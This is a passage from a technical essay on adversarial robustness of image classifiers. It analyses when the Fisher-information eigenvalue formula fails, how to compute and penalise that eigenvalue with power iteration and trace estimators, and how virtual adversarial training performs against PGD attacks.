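The same reasoning works for any number of classes, as long as the logits change linearly. Suppose $\delta$ changes the logits by $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and let $s$ be the largest of these changes minus the smallest. At each point on the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the second derivative of the divergence is the variance of the $v_i$ under the model's prediction at that point. The formula uses the variance at $x$, $\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$, for the whole line.

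In fact the variance changes, at a rate equal to the third central moment of the $v_i$. That moment is at most $s$ times the variance, so over the whole line the variance can grow or shrink by a factor of at most $e^s$. Integrating twice gives

$$\frac{2(e^{-s} - 1 + s)}{s^2} \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta} \;\le\; \frac{2(e^{s} - 1 - s)}{s^2}$$

For $s = 0.1$ the true divergence is within about 3.5% of the formula. For $s = 1$ it can be from 0.74 to 1.44 times the formula, and for $s = 5$ from 0.32 to 11.4 times. The two ratios in the table's last row, where $s = 5$, are 0.32 and 7.9.

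This is a problem for a defence, because an attacker has to remove the top logit's whole lead to change a prediction. In the two-class model, a lead of more than 1 means a probability above 73%. For any prediction more confident than that, the decision boundary is too far from the input for the formula to be reliable there.

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) starts from the same eigenvalue formula and concludes that adversarial training is equivalent to regularising the Fisher information. This holds for perturbations that change the logits very little, but not for attacks that change confident predictions.

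Miyato and colleagues note that for small $\epsilon$, the weight of their penalty and $\epsilon^2$ have the same effect, since each multiplies $\lambda_{\max}$, so only one of them needs tuning. At larger $\epsilon$ this no longer holds, and the two must be tuned together. On CIFAR-10, where the aim was accuracy with few labels, the $\epsilon$ that worked best was so large that the perturbed images were "on the verge of total corruption". Their method can use such distances because it takes only the direction of the perturbation from the quadratic approximation and then computes the divergence itself at distance $\epsilon$.

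### Confidence alone can lower the eigenvalue

Now multiply all the logits of the two-class model by a constant $c$. The sign of $z$ stays the same at every input, so the classifier makes exactly the same decisions and has exactly the same adversarial examples. The weights become $cw$ and the lead becomes $cz$, so the distance to the boundary is still $cz/(c\|w\|_2) = 0.5$. But the eigenvalue falls sharply:

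| Scale $c$ | Lead | $\lambda_{\max}$ | Formula at $\epsilon = 0.5$ | True divergence at $\epsilon = 0.5$ | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.665 | 0.083 | 0.653 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.0023 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.00028 | 0.000034 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

Tripling the logits makes $\lambda_{\max}$ about 2,400 times smaller without moving the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss doesn't prevent this on a correctly classified input, because it also falls, from 0.0067 to 0.000045 when the logits double. Both parts of the training objective therefore reward the model for becoming more confident.

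The effect is not special to two classes. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* derives an approximation for confident predictions in which one rival class holds nearly all the remaining probability. If $g$ is the lead over that rival, then

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx e^{-g}\, \|\nabla g\|_2^2$$

Multiplying the logits by $c$ turns this into $c^2 e^{-cg}\|\nabla g\|_2^2$, which approaches zero for large $c$ because the exponential shrinks faster than $c^2$ grows. The same paper nevertheless describes an input with a confident prediction as lying in "a stable and robust region". The three rescaled models are a counterexample, since the input is equally close to the boundary in all of them.

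Trained networks do saturate. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defence and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was so small that the computer rounded it to exactly zero, and the attack achieved little. They then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000. This restored the gradients without changing any decision, and the same attack then gave a much lower and more accurate figure for robustness. Saturation also shrinks $\lambda_{\max}$, though they did not compute it.

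Attack designers have dealt with the problem by using quantities that do not depend on the scale of the logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which describes one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, proves that multiplying the logits by any positive constant $c$ leaves the attack's output unchanged. The attack uses differences between logits and the gradients of those differences. For example, it estimates the distance to the boundary as $g/\|\nabla g\|_2$, where $g$ is a logit difference, and $c$ cancels out of this ratio but not out of $\lambda_{\max}$.

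### What changes in a ReLU network

The analysis so far has assumed that the logits are linear in the input, but in a ReLU network they are only piecewise linear. *Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks* (2022) defines the piece around $x$ as the set of inputs that activate the same hidden units as $x$. The logit gradients are constant within this region and jump at its boundary. $F(x)$ is computed from gradients at $x$, so it contains no information about the jump.

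One hidden unit is enough to show how much this can matter. Let $t$ be the distance moved from $x$ in some direction, and let the lead of the predicted class be

$$z(t) = 5 - t - 20 \max(0,\, t - 0.1)$$

At $x$ the slope is 1, so $\lambda_{\max} = 0.0066$, a hundredth of its value in the first example. A straight-line extrapolation puts the boundary at a distance of 5. But at $t = 0.1$ the hidden unit switches on and the slope becomes 21, so the boundary is actually at $t = 1/3$. At $t = 0.5$ the formula gives a divergence of 0.0008, while the true value is 3.47, about 4,000 times as much. Measuring the gradients at $x$ more accurately would not help, because the hidden unit's output and gradient are both zero there.

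Whether such jumps matter depends on the size of the region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) compares the distance from $x$ to the edge of its region with the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, as calculated from the region's linear function. If the calculated boundary is at least as close as the edge, it is the true one, and the calculation gives the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. If the edge is closer, the smallest perturbation may lie outside the region, where the gradients at $x$ no longer apply. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the same condition for its result, which constructs an adversarial example from the size of the output and its gradient at $x$.

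*Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks* notes that training can enlarge the regions. This would make the gradients at $x$ valid over a longer distance, but it would not by itself make the formula accurate. The two-class linear model has a single region covering the whole input space, and the formula was still wrong by a factor of eight there.

### The eigenvector belongs to the $\ell_2$ norm

Most published defences are for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and the top eigenvector is the solution only for $\ell_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ describes a box. The smallest $\ell_2$ ball that contains the box has radius $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which gives the bound

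$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2 d\, \lambda_{\max}$$

For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per input value, the smallest ball containing the box of allowed perturbations has a radius of about 1.74, and the largest ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 0.0314. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, therefore bounds the quadratic term's worst case between $0.0005\,\lambda_{\max}$ and $1.5\,\lambda_{\max}$, where the upper bound is 3,072 times the lower.

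Both ends of this range are possible, even for models with the same $\lambda_{\max}$. Take two linear models with 3,072 inputs, each with $\|w\|_2 = 10$ and a lead of 5, so that both have $\lambda_{\max} = 0.665$. The first spreads its weight evenly over all the inputs, and the second puts all of it on one input. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves every input by 8/255 in the harmful direction, which lowers the lead by 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights. For the first model this sum is 554, and the lead falls from 5 to about $-12.4$, a confident mistake. For the second the sum is 10, and the lead falls only to 4.7.

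With more than two classes, even finding the worst point for the quadratic term is difficult. A convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, and this box has $2^{3072}$ corners. Using the ball that encloses the box makes the distance problem worse, because the ball extends well beyond the usual $\ell_2$ budget.

Some other budgets do lead back to an eigenvalue. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks that reword a sentence so that a classifier of financial news misclassifies its sentiment. Because no $\ell_p$ norm measures how much a paraphrase changes the meaning of a sentence, they use a second language model that turns each sentence into a vector, and require that vector to move by no more than $\eta$. If $u$ describes a small rewording, $u^\top A u$ is approximately the squared movement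 of the attacked model's internal representation, and $u^\top B u$ that of the second model's vector. The attacker maximises the first quantity while keeping the second within $\eta^2$. The solution satisfies $Au = \lambda Bu$, so $\lambda$ is a generalised eigenvalue, and the maximum is $\eta^2$ times the largest $\lambda$. When $B$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary $\ell_2$ problem.

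$A$ and $B$ are products of Jacobians and contain no class probabilities, so overconfidence does not shrink them the way it shrinks $F(x)$. The generalised eigenvalue also does not depend on the coordinates chosen for $u$, whereas the eigenvalues of $F(x)$ depend on the units of the input. But the method needs a budget of the form $u^\top B u \le \eta^2$, which describes an ellipsoid and cannot describe a box for any choice of $B$.

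Distance from the input also limits Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's result. They derive an exact condition for the linearised model, in which a paraphrase can flip the decision if the largest possible movement of the score exceeds the margin, the score's distance from the boundary. For the real, curved model they add an error term. A flip is certain if the linear movement exceeds the margin plus the error, and impossible if it is less than the margin minus the error. Between these thresholds, the linear calculation cannot determine whether a flip is possible. The error grows with $\eta^2$, and they state that for budgets far beyond the linear range the bounds have "no immediate content" for the original models.

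### What the measured error shows

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, which proposes $\lambda_{\max}$ as a score for comparing models, contains both a bound on the formula's error and a measurement of it. The bound assumes that no third derivative of the divergence exceeds some constant $M$. The error $R_3$ then satisfies

$$|R_3| \le \frac{M d^{3/2}}{6} \|\delta\|_2^3, \qquad |R_3| \le \frac{M d^3}{6} \|\delta\|_\infty^3$$

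The paper does not estimate $M$, and the powers of $d$ are very large. Its experiments enlarged all images to $224 \times 224$ pixels, so $d = 150{,}528$, and at 8/255 the second bound is about $1.8 \times 10^{10}\, M$. This bound confirms that the error is third-order but puts no useful limit on the error's size.

The measurement used 500 CIFAR-10 images and four networks, all trained on adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The paper also reports how often a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 succeeded on networks with the same average $\lambda_{\max}$:

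| Network | Average $\lambda_{\max}$ | Measured error at up to 8/255 | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.000027 | 97% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.00068 | 89% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 0.000058 | 56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 0.0017 | 95% |

The paper divides each error by $\lambda_{\max}$, gets ratios below 0.001, and concludes that the error is negligible in practice. But it should compare the error with the quadratic term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$. That term depends on the direction of $\delta$, and the paper gives only the maximum size of $\delta$.

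If the directions were random, the quadratic term would be tiny too. When every input number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the term averages $\frac{1}{2}(8/255)^2$ times the trace of the Fisher information matrix, and with ten classes the trace is at most $9\lambda_{\max}$. For the ResNet this average is at most 0.0034, so an error of 0.00068 would be at least 20% of it.

The directions were more likely random or otherwise harmless than produced by an attack, which would make the small errors very hard to explain. PGD changed most of the correct predictions, and moving a two-class prediction from 90% to an even split already takes a divergence of 0.37. To be off by only 0.000027, the formula would have to match such a value to about one part in 10,000. The experiment is good evidence that the formula works for typical perturbations of this size, but it doesn't show how well the formula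 works for the ones an attacker would choose.

### Why the eigenvalue still matters

Rescaling the logits is a less effective way to reduce the penalty in training than the single-input example suggests. In the two-class model with the boundary at distance $r$, $\lambda_{\max} = z^2 p(1-p)/r^2$. As the logits grow, this rises until the lead reaches about 2.4, a probability of 92%, and then falls. An input with a lead of 1 and $\|w\|_2 = 10$ has an eigenvalue of 19.7, and doubling the logits raises it to 42.0. That increase is larger than the total decrease from doubling the logits on 34 inputs with a lead of 5. The average penalty therefore discourages higher confidence as long as a fair share of the training images have uncertain predictions.

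This protection is limited, because multiplying the logits by five would lower the eigenvalue at both kinds of input. Misclassified inputs discourage such scaling more strongly. When the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by 5, doubling the logits raises the cross-entropy loss from 5 to 10. But a large network can fit its training set almost perfectly, leaving few misclassified inputs.

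On uncertain inputs, the penalty also helps by pushing the decision boundary away from the data. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with a small network and two clusters of points in the plane, 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled. Early in training, the boundary ran through the clusters, and their penalty was largest for the points beside it. The boundary later moved into the gap between the clusters. Their penalty was the divergence at a finite distance, but $\lambda_{\max}$ is largest in the same places because $p(1-p)$ peaks at the boundary.

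A large eigenvalue is also a reliable sign that an input is vulnerable. In the two-class linear model, the peak at a lead of 2.4 means that $\lambda_{\max}$ can never exceed $0.44/r^2$, so an eigenvalue of 25 proves that the boundary is within 0.13. For any step towards the boundary that does not cross it, the true divergence is at least as large as the formula gives. Predictions can therefore stay stable in KL divergence only if $\lambda_{\max}$ is small. In a general network this holds for small enough perturbations, since $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$ is the leading term of the worst-case divergence.

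*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) proves that low Fisher information limits the change in KL divergence under small perturbations, and turns this limit into a robustness guarantee. For perturbations of a realistic size, the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the Fisher matrix $F$ has to be small throughout the perturbation budget, not only at $x$. Along any path that takes the probability from 0.9933 to 0.5, the Fisher lengths $\sqrt{\delta^\top F\,\delta}$ of the small steps $\delta$ add up to at least 1.41. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is at most $\Lambda$ everywhere within a distance of 0.5 from $x$, the Fisher length of a straight path to any point in that region is at most $0.5\sqrt{\Lambda}$. No perturbation in the budget can then reach the decision boundary unless $\Lambda$ is at least 7.9.

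The first example satisfies this condition at $x$, where the eigenvalue is 0.665, but not at the boundary, where it is 25. Tripling the logits lowers the eigenvalue at $x$ to 0.00028 and raises it at the boundary to 225. A penalty computed only at the training images therefore decreases, even though the eigenvalue at the boundary has increased.

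## How can the largest eigenvalue be penalised without building the matrix?

Penalising $\lambda_{\max}$ requires computing its value at every training image and its gradient with respect to the network's weights. Doing this from the full matrix is impractical for realistic images. For one ImageNet photograph, $F(x)$ has $150{,}528^2$ entries, about 22.7 billion, which would take up about 90 gigabytes in single precision. But $F(x)$ has at most $K-1$ non-zero eigenvalues for $K$ classes, and multiplying a vector by $F(x)$ doesn't require building the matrix. The practical methods use one or both of these facts.

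### The exact value from a small matrix

Put the $K$ class gradients side by side, each scaled by the square root of its probability, to form a $d \times K$ matrix $G$ with columns $\sqrt{p_i}\, g_i$. Then $F(x) = GG^\top$. Reversing the order gives a $K \times K$ matrix,

$$P = G^\top G, \qquad P_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}\; g_i^\top g_j$$

which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. If $Pu = \lambda u$, then $F(Gu) = G(G^\top G u) = \lambda\, (Gu)$, so $Gu$ is an eigenvector of $F(x)$ with the same eigenvalue. Its length is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and dividing by that gives the unit eigenvector $v$.

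In the earlier three-class example, the gradients were $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each with probability 1/3, so

$$P = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $P$ are 1, 1/3 and 0, and the first two are also the eigenvalues of $F$. The top eigenvector of $P$ lies along $(1, 1, -2)$, and multiplying it by $G$ gives the direction $(1,1)$, as before.

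*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* uses this reduction to score trained models. With random matrices standing in for the gradients of a model with 100,000 inputs, finding the top eigenvalue took 0.0016 seconds for 10 classes and 0.26 seconds for 1,000. These times exclude computing the columns of $G$, which takes longer. Each column is the gradient of one class's log-probability and needs its own backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, the paper's full calculation took 3.2 times as long as a 20-step PGD attack on the same ResNet-18, and 1.3 times as long on a vision transformer.

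### Differentiating the eigenvalue

Training also needs the gradient of $\lambda_{\max}$ with respect to the weights $\theta$. Since $\lambda_{\max} = v^\top F v$, a small change in the weights changes it by

$$d\lambda_{\max} = v^\top (dF)\, v + 2\, (dv)^\top F v = v^\top (dF)\, v + 2\lambda_{\max}\, (dv)^\top v$$

The last term is zero because $v$ keeps length 1, so any small change in it is at right angles to $v$. One can therefore treat $v$ as a constant and differentiate only $F$. (This fails if the top two eigenvalues are equal, because the top eigenvector is then not unique.)

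With $v$ fixed, the penalty is $\sum_i p_i (g_i^\top v)^2$, which depends only on how fast each log-probability changes along one direction. Two forward passes are enough to estimate all $K$ rates:

$$g_i^\top v \approx \frac{\log p_i(x+hv) - \log p_i(x-hv)}{2h}$$

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* uses this formula, with $h$ around 0.001, for models whose gradients are unavailable. In training it avoids double backpropagation through all $K$ class gradients. The whole procedure is:

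```
for each class i:
    column i of G = sqrt(p_i) * gradient of log p_i(x)   # K backward passes
P = G^T G
lambda, u = top eigenvalue and eigenvector of P
v = G u / sqrt(lambda)                                   # constant from here on
a_i = (log p_i(x + h v) - log p_i(x - h v)) / (2h)
penalty = sum of p_i * a_i^2                             # equals lambda
```

### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector $v$ without the $K$ class gradients. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $F(x)$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication turns the vector towards $v$, as in the TRADES attack.

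In the three-class example, a vector that starts along $(1,0)$ is about 6 degrees from the top eigenvector after two multiplications by $F$. The estimate $v^\top F v$ of $\lambda_{\max}$ rises from 0.667 at the start to 0.933 after one multiplication and 0.992 after two. The true value is 1, and the estimates always approach it from below.

The logit form, $F(x) = J^\top (\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top) J$, shows how to do the multiplication in three cheap steps:

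```
v = random unit vector
repeat T times:
    a = J v                     # rate of change of each logit along v
    b = p * a - (p . a) p       # K numbers, negligible work
    w = J^T b                   # gradient of b . z(x): one backward pass
    v = w / |w|
```

The first step takes about one forward pass, using either finite differences or forward-mode differentiation. Each iteration therefore takes about as much computation as one PGD step, whether there are ten classes or a thousand.

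Random search is a poor substitute. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* tried 1,000 random directions in a simulated problem with 10,000 inputs and ten classes. The largest value of $v^\top F v$ it found was 99.83% below the true eigenvalue, because nearly all of a random vector lies in the noise directions. Searching among combinations of the ten classes, with $P$ in place of $F$, reduced the error to 13.91%. The same problem affects the paper's estimates for models without gradients, which also use random directions in the input space. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the estimate was 0.0032, compared with 0.73 when calculated with gradients.

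The first step of power iteration removes the noise directions, since $F(x)$ multiplies them by zero. For CIFAR-10, this leaves at most nine directions. If the starting vector has equal components along all nine, one step brings $v^\top F v$ to at least 66% of $\lambda_{\max}$, whatever the other eight eigenvalues are. A random starting vector has less even components, so the result varies, but one step usually gives a good approximation.

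Sun gives a shortcut that needs only one backward pass. It uses the top eigenvector $q$ of the middle factor, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which depends only on the class probabilities. If $\mu$ is the eigenvalue of $q$, then $\mu \|J^\top q\|_2^2$ is a lower bound on $\lambda_{\max}$. Sun derived the bound for the parameter Fisher matrix, but the algebra is the same for inputs. The shortcut works well when two classes hold nearly all the probability. When the probabilities are even, the middle factor has no single top direction, so in the three-class example the shortcut can return anything from 1/3 to 1, depending on which $q$ the calculation finds. Sun saw this contrast when estimating the diagonal entries of the parameter Fisher matrix. The average error was 11% for a language model fine-tuned on a three-class task, but 97% for a ResNet-50 with an untrained output layer for CIFAR-100.

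### Estimating the trace from one backward pass

The trace is cheaper still, because it involves no search for a direction:

$$\mathrm{tr}\, F(x) = \sum_i p_i\, \|g_i\|_2^2$$

This is an average over classes drawn from the model's prediction, so drawing one class gives an unbiased estimate:

```
draw a class i with probability p_i(x)
g = gradient of log p_i(x)          # one backward pass
penalty = |g|^2
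```

The low rank of $F(x)$ keeps the trace within a fixed factor of $\lambda_{\max}$:

$$\lambda_{\max} \le \mathrm{tr}\, F(x) \le (K-1)\, \lambda_{\max}$$

With two classes, the trace equals $\lambda_{\max}$, but on ImageNet it can be up to 999 times as large. A small trace guarantees a small $\lambda_{\max}$, but penalising the trace also suppresses sensitivity in directions that matter less to an attacker.

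The one-label estimate is very noisy when the model is confident. In the two-class linear model with $\|w\|_2 = 10$ and a probability of 0.99 for the first class, the trace is 0.99. In 99% of draws the label is the first class and the estimate is 0.01, and in the other 1% it is 98. Most updates therefore apply almost no penalty, while a few apply a very large one.

Sun's estimator fixes this with random signs. It gives each class a random sign $\xi_i = \pm 1$ and takes the gradient of

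$$\sum_i \xi_i \sqrt{p_i}\, \log p_i(x)$$

with the factors $\sqrt{p_i}$ held constant. The squared length of this gradient is an unbiased estimate of the trace, because the products of different classes' terms cancel on average. It also takes one backward pass. In the same two-class example it returns 0.79 or 1.19 with equal probability. Sun proves that for every diagonal entry, the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the true value.

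Backpropagating through a sampled penalty can reduce it only by shrinking the logit gradients, not by making the prediction more confident. The sampling probabilities $p_i$ depend on the weights, but backpropagating through $\|g_i\|_2^2$ ignores this, so the resulting gradient is, on average, that of the penalty with the sampling probabilities held fixed. The probabilities also affect $g_i$ itself, which is the gradient of one logit minus the mean gradient of all of them. Changing the probabilities shifts this mean, but the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points, so a small shift has no first-order effect on the penalty.

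This error may help a defence, because a model can lower $\lambda_{\max}$ by becoming more confident, without moving the decision boundary. However, confident inputs still contribute little to the penalty. Adding the term $\|g_i\|_2^2 \log p_i(x)$, with $\|g_i\|_2^2$ held constant, gives the exact gradient.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues combined a power step with a direct measurement of the divergence. Their method, virtual adversarial training (VAT), adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

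$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(x) \,\|\, p(x+r) \right), \qquad r \approx \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(x) \,\|\, p(x+r) \right)$$

They wrote $r$ for the perturbation. The adversary is "virtual" because it uses the model's own prediction in place of the correct label. They designed the method to improve accuracy on ordinary images, particularly when few of them have labels.

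To find $r$, VAT starts with a random unit vector $u$ and approximates the product $Fu$. The gradient of the divergence at a tiny perturbation $\xi u$ is about $\xi F u$, so one forward and one backward pass give the product up to the factor $\xi$, which disappears when the result is rescaled. Miyato and colleagues set $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$ in all their 2017 experiments.

```
u = random unit vector
repeat T times:                                  # T = 1 in practice
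    g = gradient with respect to r of D(p(x), p(x + r)), at r = xi * u
    u = g / |g|
r = eps * u                                      # constant from here on
penalty = D(p(x), p(x + r)), with p(x) constant
loss = -log p_y(x) + alpha * penalty
```

In 2015, Miyato and colleagues noted that an exact method for computing the product $Fu$ already existed, but they chose finite differences because the exact method was awkward in some software of the time.

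The penalty's gradient ignores two ways in which the penalty depends on the weights. The first is through $r$. Miyato and colleagues tried including the derivative of $r$ in 2015 and found it so volatile that the penalty no longer worked as a regulariser. If $r$ were the exact maximiser, leaving this derivative out would cause no error, for the same reason that $v$ can be treated as a constant when differentiating $\lambda_{\max}$. But after a single power step $r$ is only approximate, and its derivative mostly reflects the random start.

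The second is through $p(x)$. When it is held constant, training moves the prediction at $x+r$ towards the one at $x$, but not the reverse. Miyato and colleagues found that this improved accuracy further. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) instead let the gradient flow through both predictions on unlabelled images, and the model learned to give every class the same probability on those images. This makes the divergence zero, but accuracy on test images stayed close to chance.

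For small $\epsilon$ and many power steps, the penalty approaches $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}$, and Miyato and colleagues give its gradient as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon^2\, \nabla_\theta \lambda_{\max}$$

With $p(x)$ held constant, this is correct only as an average over many updates. In the two-class model, let $\|w\|_2 = 10$, the lead be 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The penalty's gradient with respect to the constant $b$ is 0.0192 if $r$ raises the lead and $-0.0201$ if $r$ lowers it. The random start makes both equally likely, and their average, $-0.00045$, agrees with the formula. The gradient in each update is over 40 times larger than this average. For networks with piecewise linear logits, such as ReLU networks, the large parts cancel in the same way.

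For small $\epsilon$, the weight on $\lambda_{\max}$ is $\frac{1}{2}\alpha\epsilon^2$, so it can be set by adjusting either $\epsilon$ or $\alpha$. Miyato and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1 in their main experiments and tuned only $\epsilon$.

VAT penalises the true divergence rather than its quadratic approximation, which should help it as a defence at larger $\epsilon$. When the logits tripled in the earlier two-class example, $\lambda_{\max}$ fell sharply but the true divergence at the boundary rose slightly, so becoming more confident does not reduce a model's VAT penalty there.

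In VAT, the random start determines the sign of $r$, so about half the perturbations point away from the boundary, where the divergence is much smaller. Uesato and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they ran PGD on the KL divergence, where the attack would keep raising the probability of the predicted class if the random start had raised it. They got better results by attacking the predicted class as if it were the correct label.

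### Computation per update

The table lists the number of backward passes per training update, including the one for the ordinary loss. The two methods that measure $\lambda_{\max}$ itself use the symmetric difference from the first pseudocode, which adds two passes.

| Method | Backward passes | With 10 classes | With 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace, one backward pass for the estimate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
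| VAT, one power step | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $\lambda_{\max}$ by power iteration, $T$ steps | $T+3$ | $T+3$ | $T+3$ |
| Exact $\lambda_{\max}$ | $K+3$ | 13 | 1,003 |
| Adversarial training, 7 PGD steps | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, 10 PGD steps | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The second pass for the trace is a double backpropagation, which takes about twice as long as an ordinary one because it goes back through the computation of the first gradient as well as the network. The $K$ class gradients share a single forward pass, so computing them takes somewhat less time than $K$ attack steps. Even so, with ten classes the exact method saves little or no time compared with a ten-step attack, and with 1,000 classes it is impractical for training.

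Miyato and colleagues count $K+2$ passes for VAT, where their $K$ is the number of power steps rather than classes. They put VAT's computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training, which assumes that the loss and the penalty use the same images. In their MNIST experiments with few labels, each update used 64 images for the loss and 256 for the penalty. With one pass per image for the loss and two for the penalty, each update takes nine times the computation of an update on the 64 labelled images alone.

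### Random perturbations penalise the trace

If VAT skips the power step, $r$ is a random vector of length $\epsilon$. Miyato and colleagues call this random perturbation training. As with the random noise discussed earlier, its average effect depends on the trace divided by $d$, so for small $\epsilon$ it penalises the trace very weakly. In the quadratic approximation, VAT's penalty on MNIST is at least $784/9$, or about 87, times as large as that of random perturbation training at the same $\epsilon$.

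A larger weight can compensate for this, but random directions also make the gradient noisier. Early in training on MNIST, the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient, relative to its average, was up to three times as large as with VAT. To test whether this noise explained the difference in accuracy, Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update and tuned $\alpha$ to 7. The results were still worse than VAT's with one perturbation and $\alpha = 1$, which suggests that the choice of direction itself matters.

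*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) provides similar evidence from image generation. A Wasserstein generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network, the critic, whose output must not change faster than its input. Earlier attempts to penalise violations directly sampled pairs of points without searching for violations, and worked poorly on CIFAR-10. Terjék used VAT's power step to find the second point of each pair, and the direct penalty became competitive with the best methods of the time.

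### Accuracy on clean images

Miyato and colleagues compared both kinds of perturbation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the percentage of unperturbed test images that each network misclassified. The networks in the last two rows were trained mostly on unlabelled images.

| Dataset and labels | No penalty | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
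| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not reported | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not reported | 18.56 | 14.87 |

The MNIST network had four fully connected hidden layers, and the others were convolutional networks. On MNIST, VAT also had a lower error than one-step adversarial training with the correct labels, which got 0.79% with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and 0.71% with $\ell_2$. VAT's best $\epsilon$ there was 2.0, far beyond the range where the quadratic formula is accurate for a confident prediction.

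More power steps did not reduce the error. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a larger network, it was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues concluded that the largest eigenvalue must be much larger than the second. That may be true, but the low rank of $F(x)$ is enough to explain why one step recovers most of the largest eigenvalue, even without a large gap between the two.

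Adding a term that rewards confident predictions reduced the 14.18% to 13.15%. This term makes sense when the aim is to label unlabelled images, but it would be risky in a defence based on $\lambda_{\max}$ because it encourages saturation.

### Robustness under attack

Miyato and colleagues tested whether VAT made a network more stable. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, generated virtual adversarial examples from each, and had both networks classify both sets. When the perturbations were visible but left the image recognisable, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on both sets. When larger perturbations made the images unrecognisable, it changed its answer more often than the other network, which kept the original label.

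This is a weak test of robustness. The perturbations came from the same search that VAT uses in training, which is designed to change the prediction, not necessarily to make it wrong. An attacker who knows the correct label can take many steps towards the nearest wrong class.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, tested a related method against a seven-step PGD attack. They trained on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 5,000 or 10,000 images. They perturbed both labelled and unlabelled images, using the network's predicted class as the label for the unlabelled ones. They describe the version with one attack step as almost equivalent to VAT. All results are for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

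| Labels | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Seven steps, labelled images only | 60.57% | 30.54% |
| 5,000 | One step, all images | 67.14% | 0.12% |
| 5,000 | Seven steps, all images | 60.46% | 33.54% |
| 10,000 | Seven steps, labelled images only | 73.79% | 37.48% |
| 10,000 | One step, all images | 78.64% | 2.27% |
| 10,000 | Seven steps, all images | 73.35% | 42.48% |

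One-step training gave the best clean accuracy and almost no robustness. But unlike VAT, the method has no power iteration, uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and trains on cross-entropy with a single predicted class instead of the KL divergence. The perturbations may also have been too small. Zhai and colleagues give a step size of 2/255 for the seven-step attack, and if they also used it for the one-step version, that step covered only a quarter of the test budget. One step can be enough, since Wong and colleagues got robust networks from single-step adversarial training.

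Uesato and colleagues tested a version of VAT that is closer to the original. It keeps the KL divergence and the constant $p(x)$, but replaces the power step, which suits only $\ell_2$, with a single signed gradient step of the full length $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, replacing that single step with ten PGD steps raised accuracy under a 20-step attack by 6.4 percentage points. On SVHN, where the perturbation budget was only 0.01, the difference was 1.6 points.

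The same comparison puts their VAT version about 6.5 points above training on the labelled CIFAR-10 images alone, so the penalty added some robustness, though probably not most of it. Their ten-step method also used ordinary adversarial training on the labelled images, and they describe the number of steps as the main difference between the two methods, so the VAT version probably did the same. This could also explain why their one-step result is so much better than that of Zhai and colleagues, whose one-step version used the weaker attack on the labelled images too.

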